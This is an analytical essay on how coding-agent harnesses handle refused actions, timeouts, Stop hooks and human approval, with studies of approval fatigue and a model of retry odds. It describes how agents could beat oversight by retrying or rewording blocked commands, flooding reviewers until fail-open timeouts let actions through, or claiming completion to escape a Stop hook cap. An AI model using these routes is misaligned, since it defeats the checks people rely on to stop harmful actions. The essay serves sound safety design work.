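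A more informative refusal can shorten such a series. In September 2026, most refusals contained only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". By November, the message usually named the rule the classifier had applied, such as the one against data exfiltration (sending data out without permission). An agent that knows the rule is more likely to find an acceptable alternative on its next attempt than one that has to guess.

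To address missing context, Codex gives its reviewer relevant tool outputs and lets it run read-only checks, though it rarely does. In the temporary folder example, the reviewer could find out which folder the command would delete. This approach may well produce fewer clusters of false blocks, but tool outputs may carry prompt injections, which is the main reason Anthropic withholds them from its classifier. Anthropic also found that its classifier did worse on overeager actions when it received tool outputs and the agent's own messages.

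Handing the decision to a person makes sense whether the agent or the classifier is at fault, as long as the person has the missing information and uses it.

### Runs with no user present

Developers also run Claude Code from scripts, with no interface for prompting anyone. Anthropic's March rule ended these runs at the threshold. By September 2026, Anthropic had replaced it with the current rule, which only keeps the action blocked. Developers who want a different response can connect a tool that answers permission prompts.

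The rule may have changed because of false blocks, which never end a run under the newer version. Under the March rule, classifier errors alone would have ended about half of all runs with 5,000 harmless reviewed actions, and clusters of errors would have ended others much earlier.

In these runs, however, the thresholds no longer have any effect. The March rule ended every run after at most 20 blocks, but the newer rule has no such cap. A cap matters because a classifier that misses some dangerous actions may pass one on a later attempt.

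In September, Anthropic still had a separate limit for network access. Once the classifier evaluated and denied a connection to a host, the harness reused that denial for the rest of an unattended run, so the agent could not get a new verdict by asking again. As of November, the agent instead names the hosts each command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command.

Developers now have to choose auto mode for these runs. Since version 2.1.302, a scripted run with no permission mode set starts in manual mode, where the harness denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged that approval in advance. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic added a setting for ordinary terminal sessions that denies calls that would otherwise wait for a prompt, and lets the turn continue. If the engineer in the example switched it on before going to bed, the deployment would still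 not happen, but the agent could work on other parts of the task overnight.

Codex's circuit breaker works whether or not a user is present, because the harness can abort the turn itself. It therefore limits repeated attempts in every turn, but aborting leaves the task unfinished until someone starts a new turn.

### Checks at the end of a task

The counters above concern actions that an agent tries to take. A Stop hook, by contrast, is a user-written check that runs when Claude Code's agent tries to finish. If the hook blocks, the harness passes its reason to the agent as the next instruction, the agent continues the turn, and the hook runs again when the agent next tries to finish.

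This arrangement works as long as the agent can satisfy the check. Mensch's *Cap your AI assistant's retry storms before the gate becomes the problem* describes cases where it could not. Some hooks had bugs. Others read a file while the agent was still writing it, or rejected a newly written override file because its timestamp was older than that of something the hook had just refreshed. Each time the agent tried to finish, the hook wrongly objected, and no timeout ended the loop. Mensch's team kept three recovery instructions for the agent for this type of failure alone. A person watching the session could step in, but nobody was watching a background job at night.

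Anthropic addressed the problem in version 2.1.143 of Claude Code, which Matins (2026), a briefing on software releases, dates to 16 May 2026. The release notes, copied in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.143*, list a fix for Stop hooks "looping forever" that ends the turn with a warning after eight consecutive blocks. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, once Stop hooks have continued the turn eight times in a row, the harness overrides the next block and ends the turn. Users can raise the cap.

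The override leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. The risk is that someone treats unverified work as finished. A person who reads the warning can rerun the tests, but a script that collects the agent's work may never process it.

The count of objections resets to zero each time the agent calls a tool, so the cap takes effect only when the agent answers a long series of objections with text alone. If a hook objects that the tests fail, and the agent edits the code and runs the tests again, the next objection starts a new count. The cap therefore does not cut short an agent that is making real attempts to fix the problem.

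Because of the same reset, a faulty hook can still trap an agent indefinitely if the agent uses a tool between attempts, for instance to refresh the override file as Mensch's recovery instructions recommended. Mensch's conclusion that the agent can now always end its turn is therefore too strong under the rule as of November 2026. Claude Code's limits on refused actions include a session total for cases that the consecutive count misses, but Anthropic describes no such total for Stop hooks.

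The reset also means that an agent that keeps trying to pass the check gets no exemption from it, while one that only repeats that it has finished eventually does. If a training process counted every ended turn as a success, an agent that only repeated this claim could score as well as one that passed the check.

Hook authors can prevent many of these loops themselves. The harness passes the hook information on whether the turn is already continuing because of an earlier block, so the hook can stop blocking over a condition that will never change. For checks that wait on a slow remote system, Mensch recommends running the check in the background instead of raising the cap.

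There is no settled number for such a cap. Matins considers eight generous, because a working hook typically blocks once or twice before the agent adjusts. Codex at first let a Stop hook block only once in a row. A later code change, *stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics*, removed that limit and let hooks keep a turn going indefinitely, the same behaviour that Anthropic later treated as a bug.

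## Timeouts and missing verdicts

Counting refusals works only if the reviewer answers. A human reviewer may be asleep, a classifier's server may be overloaded, or a user-written hook may crash before it returns a verdict. The harness must then handle an action that no reviewer has approved or refused.

### From request to verdict

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes rules for each stage of an approval request. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards, and is not a standard.

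In Sato's design, a request becomes pending when the harness sends it. While it is pending, the agent may read and plan but can't change anything. A valid decision resolves the request. If time runs out first, the request expires, and the harness applies a rule the operator must choose in advance. The clock starts when the harness delivers the request or, if it can't confirm delivery, when it records an attempted delivery. A request can therefore expire before the reviewer has seen it.

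Errors can also leave the harness without a usable verdict. The check may fail to start, the connection may drop, or the answer may be in a format the harness can't parse. The harness can then fail open, letting the action proceed, or fail closed, refusing it.

An oversight system also needs a rule for late answers. Sato requires the harness to reject and log any decision that arrives after the request has expired, even one with a valid signature. Otherwise an approval at 7 a.m. could release a deployment that the harness had already refused at 1:15. Anthropic warns that if a Claude Code hook exits and leaves a background process to decide, a refusal printed after the harness has stopped reading does not block the call.

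### Why silence is not evidence of safety

How much an unanswered request reveals about an action depends on whether reviewers leave dangerous requests unanswered more or less often than harmless ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds(dangerous | no answer) = odds(dangerous) × P(no answer | dangerous) / P(no answer | harmless)

If the engineer is asleep or the reviewer's server has crashed, both probabilities on the right are 1, so the odds don't change. The odds of danger are also probably higher for these actions than for the agent's other actions, because the harness requests approval only for actions its rules haven't already cleared.

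A timeout can give some evidence of how risky a request is if the reviewer is reading the requests. A reviewer who handles alarming requests first will let harmless ones expire, while one who puts off difficult decisions will let risky ones expire. Without data on the reviewer's habits, nobody can say whether a timeout suggests a harmless request or a risky one. The harness usually can't even tell whether the reviewer is slow or absent.

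An agent needs to know whether its request was denied or timed out. Codex presents a timeout as no proof that the action is dangerous, whereas a denial, according to OpenAI, comes with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. An agent that mistook a timeout for a denial might abandon a sound plan. The opposite mistake might lead it to keep resubmitting a dangerous command. After a timeout, the action still lacks approval and hasn't been shown to be safe.

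### Hooks usually fail open

Hook systems commonly let an action proceed when a check fails to return a verdict, as many browsers' certificate checks did. One example is claude_cli_sdk, a third-party library for running Claude Code from programs written in Rust. If a hook doesn't answer in time (30 seconds by default), the library allows the action. The reason given in *hooks.rs* is that a faulty hook should never block a session permanently. One of the library's tests uses a hook that would refuse a call after an hour, sets the limit to ten milliseconds and confirms that the library allows the call.

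That reason supports having a time limit, but it doesn't settle what should happen when the limit runs out. Refusing the call would end the wait just as well. But a permanently broken hook would then refuse every call it covers, and the session could continue but do little.

Claude Code's official hooks are slightly stricter, since a call whose hook timed out must still pass the ordinary permission rules. As of November 2026, most types of hook that run before a tool call time out after ten minutes. Version 2.1.295 added the setting that makes a failed command or HTTP hook block the call. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a callback hook that times out blocks the call, so developers who move a check between the two systems need to recheck its timeout behaviour.

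Ordinary mistakes have the same effect as timeouts. If a user mistypes the path to a hook's script, the script never runs and by default the action goes ahead. A script that exits with 1, the usual Unix exit code for failure, normally doesn't block the action either, because Claude Code uses code 2 for refusals.

According to OpenAI's undated *Hooks*, Codex hooks also time out after ten minutes by default. If a hook that runs before a tool call returns a decision Codex doesn't support yet, Codex marks the hook as failed and continues the call. The unsupported decisions include "ask", so a hook written to bring in a person may not do so. By contrast, Codex fails closed when a hook that answers permission requests returns certain reserved fields.

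In Cursor, a hook blocks an action by exiting with code 2. According to Cursor's undated documentation, any other nonzero code means the hook failed, and by default the action proceeds. A forum thread about version 2.5.17, *beforeShellExecution hook*, describes a hook meant to block code pushes that returned malformed output, so Cursor ran the command. The person who replied agreed that letting actions proceed when a hook fails was the wrong default for security hooks.

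Cursor also lets users make a hook fail closed, but this can lock the agent out of its shell. In another thread, *Agent Shell hard-locks*, an internal fault prevented such a hook from starting, and the lockouts often lasted several minutes.

A fail-closed setting doesn't help if the hook itself approves an action by mistake. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a Cursor user's hook refused actions correctly in manual tests but allowed them in real runs. On Windows, Cursor had put an invisible character in front of the data it sent to the hook. The script couldn't read the data, and its error handling returned "allow", which the harness couldn't distinguish from a normal approval. Tests of a hook should therefore use the input the harness actually sends.

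These defaults probably reflect the many uses of hooks, which include logging conversations, reformatting files and enforcing security policy. No single default suits every use, because work should continue when a logging hook fails but stop when the failed hook is the only check protecting the live servers. OpenAI describes its pre-call hooks as a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary, and Anthropic recommends the permission system for hard rules.

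### Claude Code's classifier fails closed

Anthropic made the opposite choice for the reviewer it runs itself. In auto mode, Claude Code denies an action if the server gives no verdict on it, which happens when the response ends too early, the harness can't read the results, or the check fails, for example by timing out.

According to Anthropic's error guide, the denial indicates whether one retry could help, and the harness delays some denials so that the agent doesn't retry immediately. After ten consecutive responses without a verdict, the harness stops the turn or, if the run is scripted, ends it with an error. The count resets when the user sends another message. Before version 2.1.280, the harness denied each action immediately and never stopped the turn, so an agent could keep sending requests to a server that never responded.

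Ten missing verdicts in a row, like a run of false blocks, almost certainly have a common cause, so an eleventh attempt would probably fail too, and little is lost by stopping.

Failing closed can still halt a lot of work over a trivial fault. Before version 2.1.216, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, so auto mode denied every action it checked until something refreshed the token. Anthropic fixed this by having the harness refresh the token and retry once, which got the classifier working again without relaxing the rule that denies actions when it fails.

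Sometimes a separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request because of earlier content in the conversation. Claude Code then blocks the action, but tells the agent that the block is not a judgment on the action and that it should continue with other tasks. A retry would only trigger the filter again. Before version 2.1.225, the agent received the same message as for a genuine refusal, and the harness counted these cases towards its limits on repeated blocks.

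### Timeout policies

Some systems let the operator choose what happens after a timeout. In HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, an undated guide to agents for industrial settings, operators assign each action to one of three lanes. Autonomous actions run without approval. Supervised actions wait for a reply and, if none comes in time, follow the timeout action the operator chose. Controlled actions run only after a person explicitly approves them.

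When an approval request times out, the agent can continue as if a person had approved, skip the action for now, or cancel it. By default, it continues after five minutes. HiveMQ says that expired requests in the controlled lane never run, yet it also applies the "continue" fallback to all lanes. Operators should therefore explicitly set controlled actions to "reject", as HiveMQ recommends.

Refusing an agent's request isn't always the cautious choice, as with the planning step that Cursor users lost. In one of HiveMQ's examples, the agent asks to stop a production line after a failed quality check. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the agent cancels the stop and the line keeps running. Before choosing a timeout action, an operator has to consider what happens if the agent does nothing.

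Sato's draft gives each contact at least 60 seconds to answer. When a contact's time runs out, the harness can notify the next person on a list within 30 seconds, suspend the matter, end the session or approve the action. If none of three contacts answers and each has 15 minutes, a request sent at 1:00 a.m. would run through the whole list by 1:46.

Sato restricts approval by timeout in several ways. The harness must first check the action against its written access policy, and suspend the matter if the policy forbids the action. It can never use approval by timeout for types of action that the operator has marked as high-value, or where the written policy called for a human decision. Once everyone on the list has failed to answer, the harness can only suspend the matter or end the session.

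### A request that expires at 1:15 a.m.

Suppose the agent migrating the billing service asks at 1:00 a.m. for permission to deploy, and the request expires after 15 minutes. The engineer will wake at 7:00. The deployment may be harmless, or it may contain a fault that charges customers twice.

| Policy at 1:15 | If the deployment is harmless | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it | The service is running by morning | Customers are charged twice for almost six hours before the engineer wakes |
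| Deny it | The deployment is late, and the engineer has to restart it | No harm |
| Pass it to another person | A colleague loses sleep, and the service is running by morning if they approve | The colleague may stop it, or may approve it half asleep |
| Park it and do other work | The deployment is late, but the agent gets other tasks done | No harm, though work that assumed the deployment may need redoing |

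At night, almost every approval request times out because the engineers who would review it are asleep. A rule that allows the action after 15 minutes therefore only delays it. For unstaffed hours, HiveMQ suggests letting the agent continue after a short timeout, but only for actions that are acceptable without approval. Its other suggestions are to notify someone on call or to run the agent only in staffed hours.

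Let q be the probability that the deployment is dangerous, H the cost of the harm and D the cost of the delay. Allowing the deployment costs qH on average, and denying it costs (1 − q)D. Allowing is cheaper only if

q < D / (D + H)

If the delay cost $500 and the harm $50,000, both invented figures, allowing the deployment would make sense only if it were less than about 1% likely to be dangerous. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied about 1% of the requests it reviewed. A denial rate is only a rough guide to danger, but a change to a live billing system is probably riskier than the average request, so allowing it would be hard to justify.

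A colleague can improve on both policies. Suppose q is 1% and the colleague would approve 20% of dangerous deployments and refuse 10% of harmless ones. Their mistakes would cost about $150 on average, compared with $495 for denying every time, so waking them is worthwhile if it costs less than about $345.

If parking the request lets the agent do $300 worth of other work that it would not have done after a denial, the cost of waiting falls from $495 to $195, and waking a colleague is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $45. When the engineer approves in the morning, the approval should cover only the deployment in the original request, because the agent may have changed the code since then. Sato requires anyone who relies on an approval to check that it matches the exact action in the signed request.

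### When the agent can affect the wait

The calculation above assumes that the agent doesn't affect whether the reviewer responds in time. In practice, the agent determines how many requests it sends and when, which affects how long each one waits.

A standard queueing model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, and that the reviewer can answer μ per hour on average, with randomly varying answer times. The reviewer takes the requests in order and still works through the expired ones. The share that wait longer than t hours is then

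e^(−(μ − λ)t), for λ < μ

If a reviewer can answer 20 requests an hour and each request expires after 15 minutes, 2.4% of requests expire when an agent sends 5 an hour. Under a fail-open rule, one action then goes through unreviewed about every eight and a half hours. When the agent sends 15 requests an hour, 29% expire and 4.3 actions an hour go through unreviewed, about 37 times as many as at the lower rate.

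This can happen without anyone intending it. An agent that splits a job into many small requests gives the reviewer more work than one that asks once for the whole job, and a fail-open rule then lets more of its actions through without a verdict. Under a fail-closed rule, the same load causes 4.3 requests an hour to expire without running, so the extra requests slow the agent's own work.

Failing closed lets anyone who can trigger requests hold up legitimate work, so Sato requires limits on how often an agent can escalate. The draft also provides for a compulsory rest period when a reviewer appears too tired to judge properly, and warns that a flood of trivial requests could force a rest period at a bad moment. Where rest periods are used, a second person must be available to take over. If expired requests were approved automatically, a flood of requests could also let actions through without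 review, which makes Sato's ban on automatic approval of high-value actions more important.

Automated reviewers don't tire, but the agent can still affect whether they return a verdict. A long task may produce a conversation too long for the classifier to check. In an interactive session, Claude Code then tries to shorten the conversation and, if that fails, asks the user whether to run the action. In an unattended run, it doesn't run the action. An agent therefore gains no permission by making its work harder to review.

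## Handing a blocked action to a person

When Claude Code's classifier has blocked too many actions, the harness asks the user. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, has a similar rule (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*). Its AI reviewer allows routine actions, blocks unsafe ones and asks the user when it can't decide. If three consecutive steps each contain a blocked action, the harness also asks the user and states the reason in the prompt. In both products, a person can then approve the kind of action the automated reviewer has been blocking. This handoff relaxes oversight if people let through dangerous actions more often than the reviewer did.

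### Why the last decision goes to a person

A person can often supply context or authority that the classifier lacks. Repeated blocks in Claude Code usually come from missing context, and the user probably knows whether an unfamiliar storage address belongs to the company. Only the owner of a shared code history can approve overwriting it. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

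*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms independently arrived at structured human oversight, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents the relevant information to a person and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. It also reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both consider approval fatigue, the tendency to approve prompts without looking closely after seeing many of them, a core weakness of this arrangement. Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce approval fatigue, as some already have with repeated login prompts.

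Older research on monitoring found similar effects. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of AI code review, cites Mackworth's finding that vigilance falls during sustained monitoring, and the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to an alarm after repeated false ones. Approval prompts are likely to cause both, because almost all of them concern harmless actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that sending too many actions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe.

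### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic tested how well people judge permission prompts before it made auto mode the default in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

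Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the remaining cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The top row matters most for an escape hatch, because it contains the 937 commands that a harness might hand to a person. Testers approved 800 of them, or 85%. If a harness sent every blocked command to people who behaved like these testers, 916 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would run (the 800 that people approved plus the 116 that the classifier missed). With no classifier, 910 would run. Letting a person overturn every block would therefore cancel the classifier's whole benefit. Claude Code asks a person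 only after repeated blocks, so the actual loss should be smaller.

People would also add little as a second check on commands the classifier allows. Requiring both approvals would stop 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%, and the developer would still have to answer a prompt for every command the classifier cleared.

Even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Some of the drop could therefore come from fast clickers, who reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, rather than from fatigue.

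These rates would change the overnight calculation for the billing service. Waking a colleague who approved 20% of dangerous deployments was well worth it. If the colleague approved 86% instead, and the other invented figures stayed the same, their mistakes would cost about $482 on average, compared with $495 for denying every time. Waking them would then be worthwhile only if it cost less than about $13.

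### How far the result carries

Anthropic builds the classifier and published the study in the post that announced auto mode as the default, so it had an interest in a favourable result. The classifier targets irreversible and destructive actions, and the study used clearly dangerous commands, so the 89% is not a general catch rate. The classifier's advantage could shrink on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised, and auto mode missed some actions that went too far. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode beats constant prompting, but points out that it still let through 11% of the commands in Anthropic's study. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection.

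The 13.6% could understate how often developers catch a dangerous command in a project that matters to them. The testers were not working with their own code or data, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and some said they pay less attention to prompts when the agent works in a controlled environment. In a follow-up survey, 30.8% of respondents said they are more careful at work than on personal projects.

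Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These users had real work at stake, which answers part of the objection. But they chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and the sample includes only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data.

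### What approval rates show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a one-week sample of Kiro's command-line sessions, Giri and Raina found that 15.8% of tool calls triggered a permission prompt and that users approved 97.1% of those prompts.

Careful reviewers might produce such high approval rates as well as inattentive ones, because if nearly all requests are harmless, nearly all deserve approval. Codex's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it sees, and boredom is an unlikely explanation. The approval rate alone therefore can't show whether a reviewer reads requests carefully or approves them by reflex.

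A more telling comparison is Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The same people evidently push back when a question engages them. But they may reject a harmless plan just because they prefer another approach, so 39% is not the rate at which an attentive person would refuse commands.

Plans may also be easier to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of them. These prompts showed commands but not their effects on the files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Reading the prompts more closely would not have told those users what they were approving.

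### Studies from outside the vendors

The largest set of decisions comes from a browser game in which players supervise a coding agent, approving or denying its commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs. On average, players missed about a third of the threats. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 35% of commands that would access credentials or other files outside the task. When the threat was in a project script rather than in the command itself, they missed about half, even though the game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt.

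Players also blocked many harmless commands. They blocked a routine command for clearing old build output 45% of the time. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

The game should make people more alert than real supervision does, because about 34% of the commands were threats and players knew that threats were coming. They were also under time pressure, which may explain why misses rose towards the end of each run. The players caught about two thirds of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's testers, who weren't expecting danger, caught about one seventh. The two groups saw different commands, so expectation may not explain the whole gap, but the testers' poor result probably had more to do with attention than with knowledge.

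Surveys suggest that many developers knowingly approve agents' actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running privileged commands or reading secrets. They found that 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that chance could explain.

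Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

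Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and suspected bots. The sample doesn't represent developers in general, and respondents described their behavior from memory. The survey also doesn't show how many of the quick approvals were mistakes.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recorded actual behaviour in a related task, reviewing code that agents submit to public projects. It followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Written comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of a reviewer's experience to the last. Approval of code by human authors in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming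 more lenient. However, the study did not directly measure code quality, and if the agents improved, some of the extra approvals were deserved.

### Does a prompt after several blocks get more attention?

All of this evidence concerns routine prompts. A prompt after three blocks is unusual, and a developer in auto mode may not have seen one for hours. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63.6% of respondents said they look more closely at unexpected requests, and 76.6% said they more carefully check requests to write, delete or gain privileges.

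Automated review makes prompts rarer. In Amazon's internal trial, about 30% of actions went to Kiro's AI reviewer, which passed about 2% of those on to the user. Users were therefore prompted for roughly 0.6% of all actions, compared with 15.8% of tool calls in the earlier sample. The two samples cover different users, but a reduction of that size should leave people much less tired.

The extra attention would be justified. Suppose that one in 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous (an invented figure), and that the classifier blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. About 18% of the blocked actions would then be dangerous, roughly 180 times the share among all reviewed actions. The two blocking rates come from different tests, so this estimate is rough, but a person who treats a prompt about a blocked action as routine greatly underestimates the risk.

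The closest test of whether people adjust is an experiment without vendor sponsorship, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied all 18 actions. For another group, a model allowed eight and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that overstepped.

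The second group saw fewer prompts, and most of them deserved a refusal. It blocked 53.9% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% in the group that saw every prompt. This difference could be chance, since the margins of error on Yan's other comparisons were more than 11 percentage points either way. But the result doesn't suggest that people look harder at a prompt because a model chose to escalate it.

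A third group of participants wrote standing rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They felt as much in control as the other groups did.

Yan's prompts described each action neutrally and didn't warn people that a model had found it suspicious. The stakes were also low, and people may reasonably welcome an unrequested call to confirm a flight. Showing people the reason for a block, as Kiro does, could lead to better decisions. But people could also learn to ignore the reason if most of the blocks they see are mistakes.

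Making a problem visible may not be enough to get people to correct it either. In a study with 48 participants, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer. The method had a more reliable effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on whether they corrected the ones they could see.

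None of these researchers measured how often developers approve a dangerous action in their own project after a classifier has blocked the agent several times. A vendor could measure this by repeating Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command in the first prompt after a run of blocks, and by showing the reason to only half the participants. The vendor should also count how often people refuse harmless commands, which Anthropic did not report for its testers. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the people who refused had recognised the danger or refused more commands in general.

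Until then, the main reasons to make a person the last resort are that people have context and authority, not that they have a better record of catching dangerous actions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. For the billing service, an engineer would read the change in the morning rather than click through a prompt at 1 a.m.

### Rules that users loosen themselves

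Frequent approval requests can also lead users to loosen permission checks in advance. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool, and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had their own shell allow rule, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% with rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad because an interpreter can run arbitrary code. Sixty-two percent of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions in the sample week started with a setting that trusts all tools, while 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the checks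 off.

Trębacz and colleagues reported similar workarounds at OpenAI and found settings that gave Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself with its checks disabled. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor likewise observe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Like the other vendors, Cursor presented its own automated reviewer as the remedy.

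Damage reports from outside the companies offer some support. Of the 290 cases of harm to users' files, 80 involved actions that the user had set the harness to approve automatically. Nobody knows how many sessions ran under such settings without trouble, so the count doesn't give a rate of harm. People also don't seem to compensate for looser settings by adding other safeguards. Wu and colleagues found no link between how much autonomy developers gave their agents and how many safeguards they used.

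A rule of this kind resembles a relaxation built into the harness, because in both cases repeated interruptions lead to a looser check. But no designer chose the rule's threshold, and the rule can outlast the session in which the user created it. The agent also influences how soon the rule appears, because sending many requests gives the user more reason to stop answering them one by one. Claude Code limits the damage by suspending the broadest rules while auto mode is on, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

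Kiro's fallback prompt combines the two kinds of loosening. In an example from Giri and Raina, the agent tries to read a file of cloud credentials, and the user sees a prompt with a note that the safety check flagged the action. The user can allow it once, deny it once, or create an allow rule. A hurried answer to one suspicious request can therefore also permit later ones.

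## How repeated attempts change the odds

In Anthropic's August study, Claude Code's classifier judged each of 1,053 dangerous commands once and missed 116 of them, or 11%. An agent that proposes a command again after a refusal gets another chance at approval, and how much this helps depends on how likely the reviewer is to repeat its refusal.

### The formula

Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous action up to n times and stops as soon as one attempt passes. Let qᵢ be the chance that attempt i passes, given that the reviewer refused all the earlier ones. The chance that at least one attempt passes is then

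1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

If earlier refusals make no difference, every qᵢ equals the gate's miss rate q, and the formula becomes

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.11, the chance of at least one miss is 29.5% after three attempts, passes one half at the sixth, and reaches 69% after ten. While nq is small, the chance after n attempts is close to nq, so doubling the number of attempts helps the agent about as much as doubling the miss rate would.

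The formula counts only attempts that remain dangerous. If the agent removes whatever the reviewer objected to and then gets approval, the gate has worked.

It also assumes that a single pass is enough. If a harmful plan needs m separate approvals and any refusal ends it, the chance of getting them all is qᵐ, assuming independence, which is only 1.2% for two steps at 11%. Requiring more approvals therefore lowers the agent's chance of success, even though retries raise it. In one of their tests of Codex's reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues found that it rejected at least one action in 96.1% of harmful runs. That rate is a good measure for a gate that stops at the first refusal, but it is too favourable for a retry gate, where the agent can propose the refused step again.

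Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the related design question of when a gate should block. A gate that blocks early may refuse work that would have done no harm, but one that waits for the few steps that run or publish something has fewer chances to block.

### Why attempts are not independent

If an agent resubmits the same command word for word and the reviewer always gives the same answer, every qᵢ after the first refusal is zero, and the total stays at q however often the agent tries. A harness can enforce this by reusing an earlier refusal, as Claude Code did for network hosts in unattended runs. An AI reviewer that judges the command again may be less consistent, because language model output is usually partly random and because the conversation has grown since the first attempt.

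An agent gains more by varying its request, such as by proposing a different command with the same result, than by repeating it. How much more depends on what the reviewer looks at. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge an action by its real effect, not its wording, which should make its verdicts on equivalent commands more consistent. Anthropic also withholds the agent's messages from the classifier, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval between attempts.

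A simple model covers the ground between these cases. After each refusal, the reviewer repeats the refusal automatically with probability ρ, and otherwise judges afresh with miss rate q. The chance that at least one of n attempts passes is then

1 − (1 − q)(1 − (1 − ρ)q)ⁿ⁻¹

Attempts are independent when ρ is 0, and the reviewer is perfectly consistent when ρ is 1. The table uses q = 0.11 and goes up to 20 attempts, the number of blocks in a session at which Claude Code pauses auto mode.

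| Attempts | Independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | Always the same verdict (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 20.5% | 12.9% | 11% |
| 10 | 69% | 47% | 19% | 11% |
| 20 | 90% | 70% | 28% | 11% |

A developer could estimate ρ by resubmitting refused commands and variants of them, then use the estimate to judge whether a limit of 20 is generous or strict.

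But the overall chance of success can be higher than it would be for independent attempts, because an agent that learns from each refusal may have a better chance on later attempts than on its first. With chances of 11%, 20% and 30% on three attempts (the last two figures are invented), the chance that at least one succeeds would be 50%. A persistent agent may learn what to change from a refusal that names the rule behind it.

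Verdicts also agree because some dangerous commands are harder to recognise than others. Results from the Anthropic study hint at this. Its human testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, or 5.2%. If the two had erred independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, and a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. People and the classifier evidently miss some of the same dangerous commands, and a single reviewer's errors on two similar commands are probably even more closely related.

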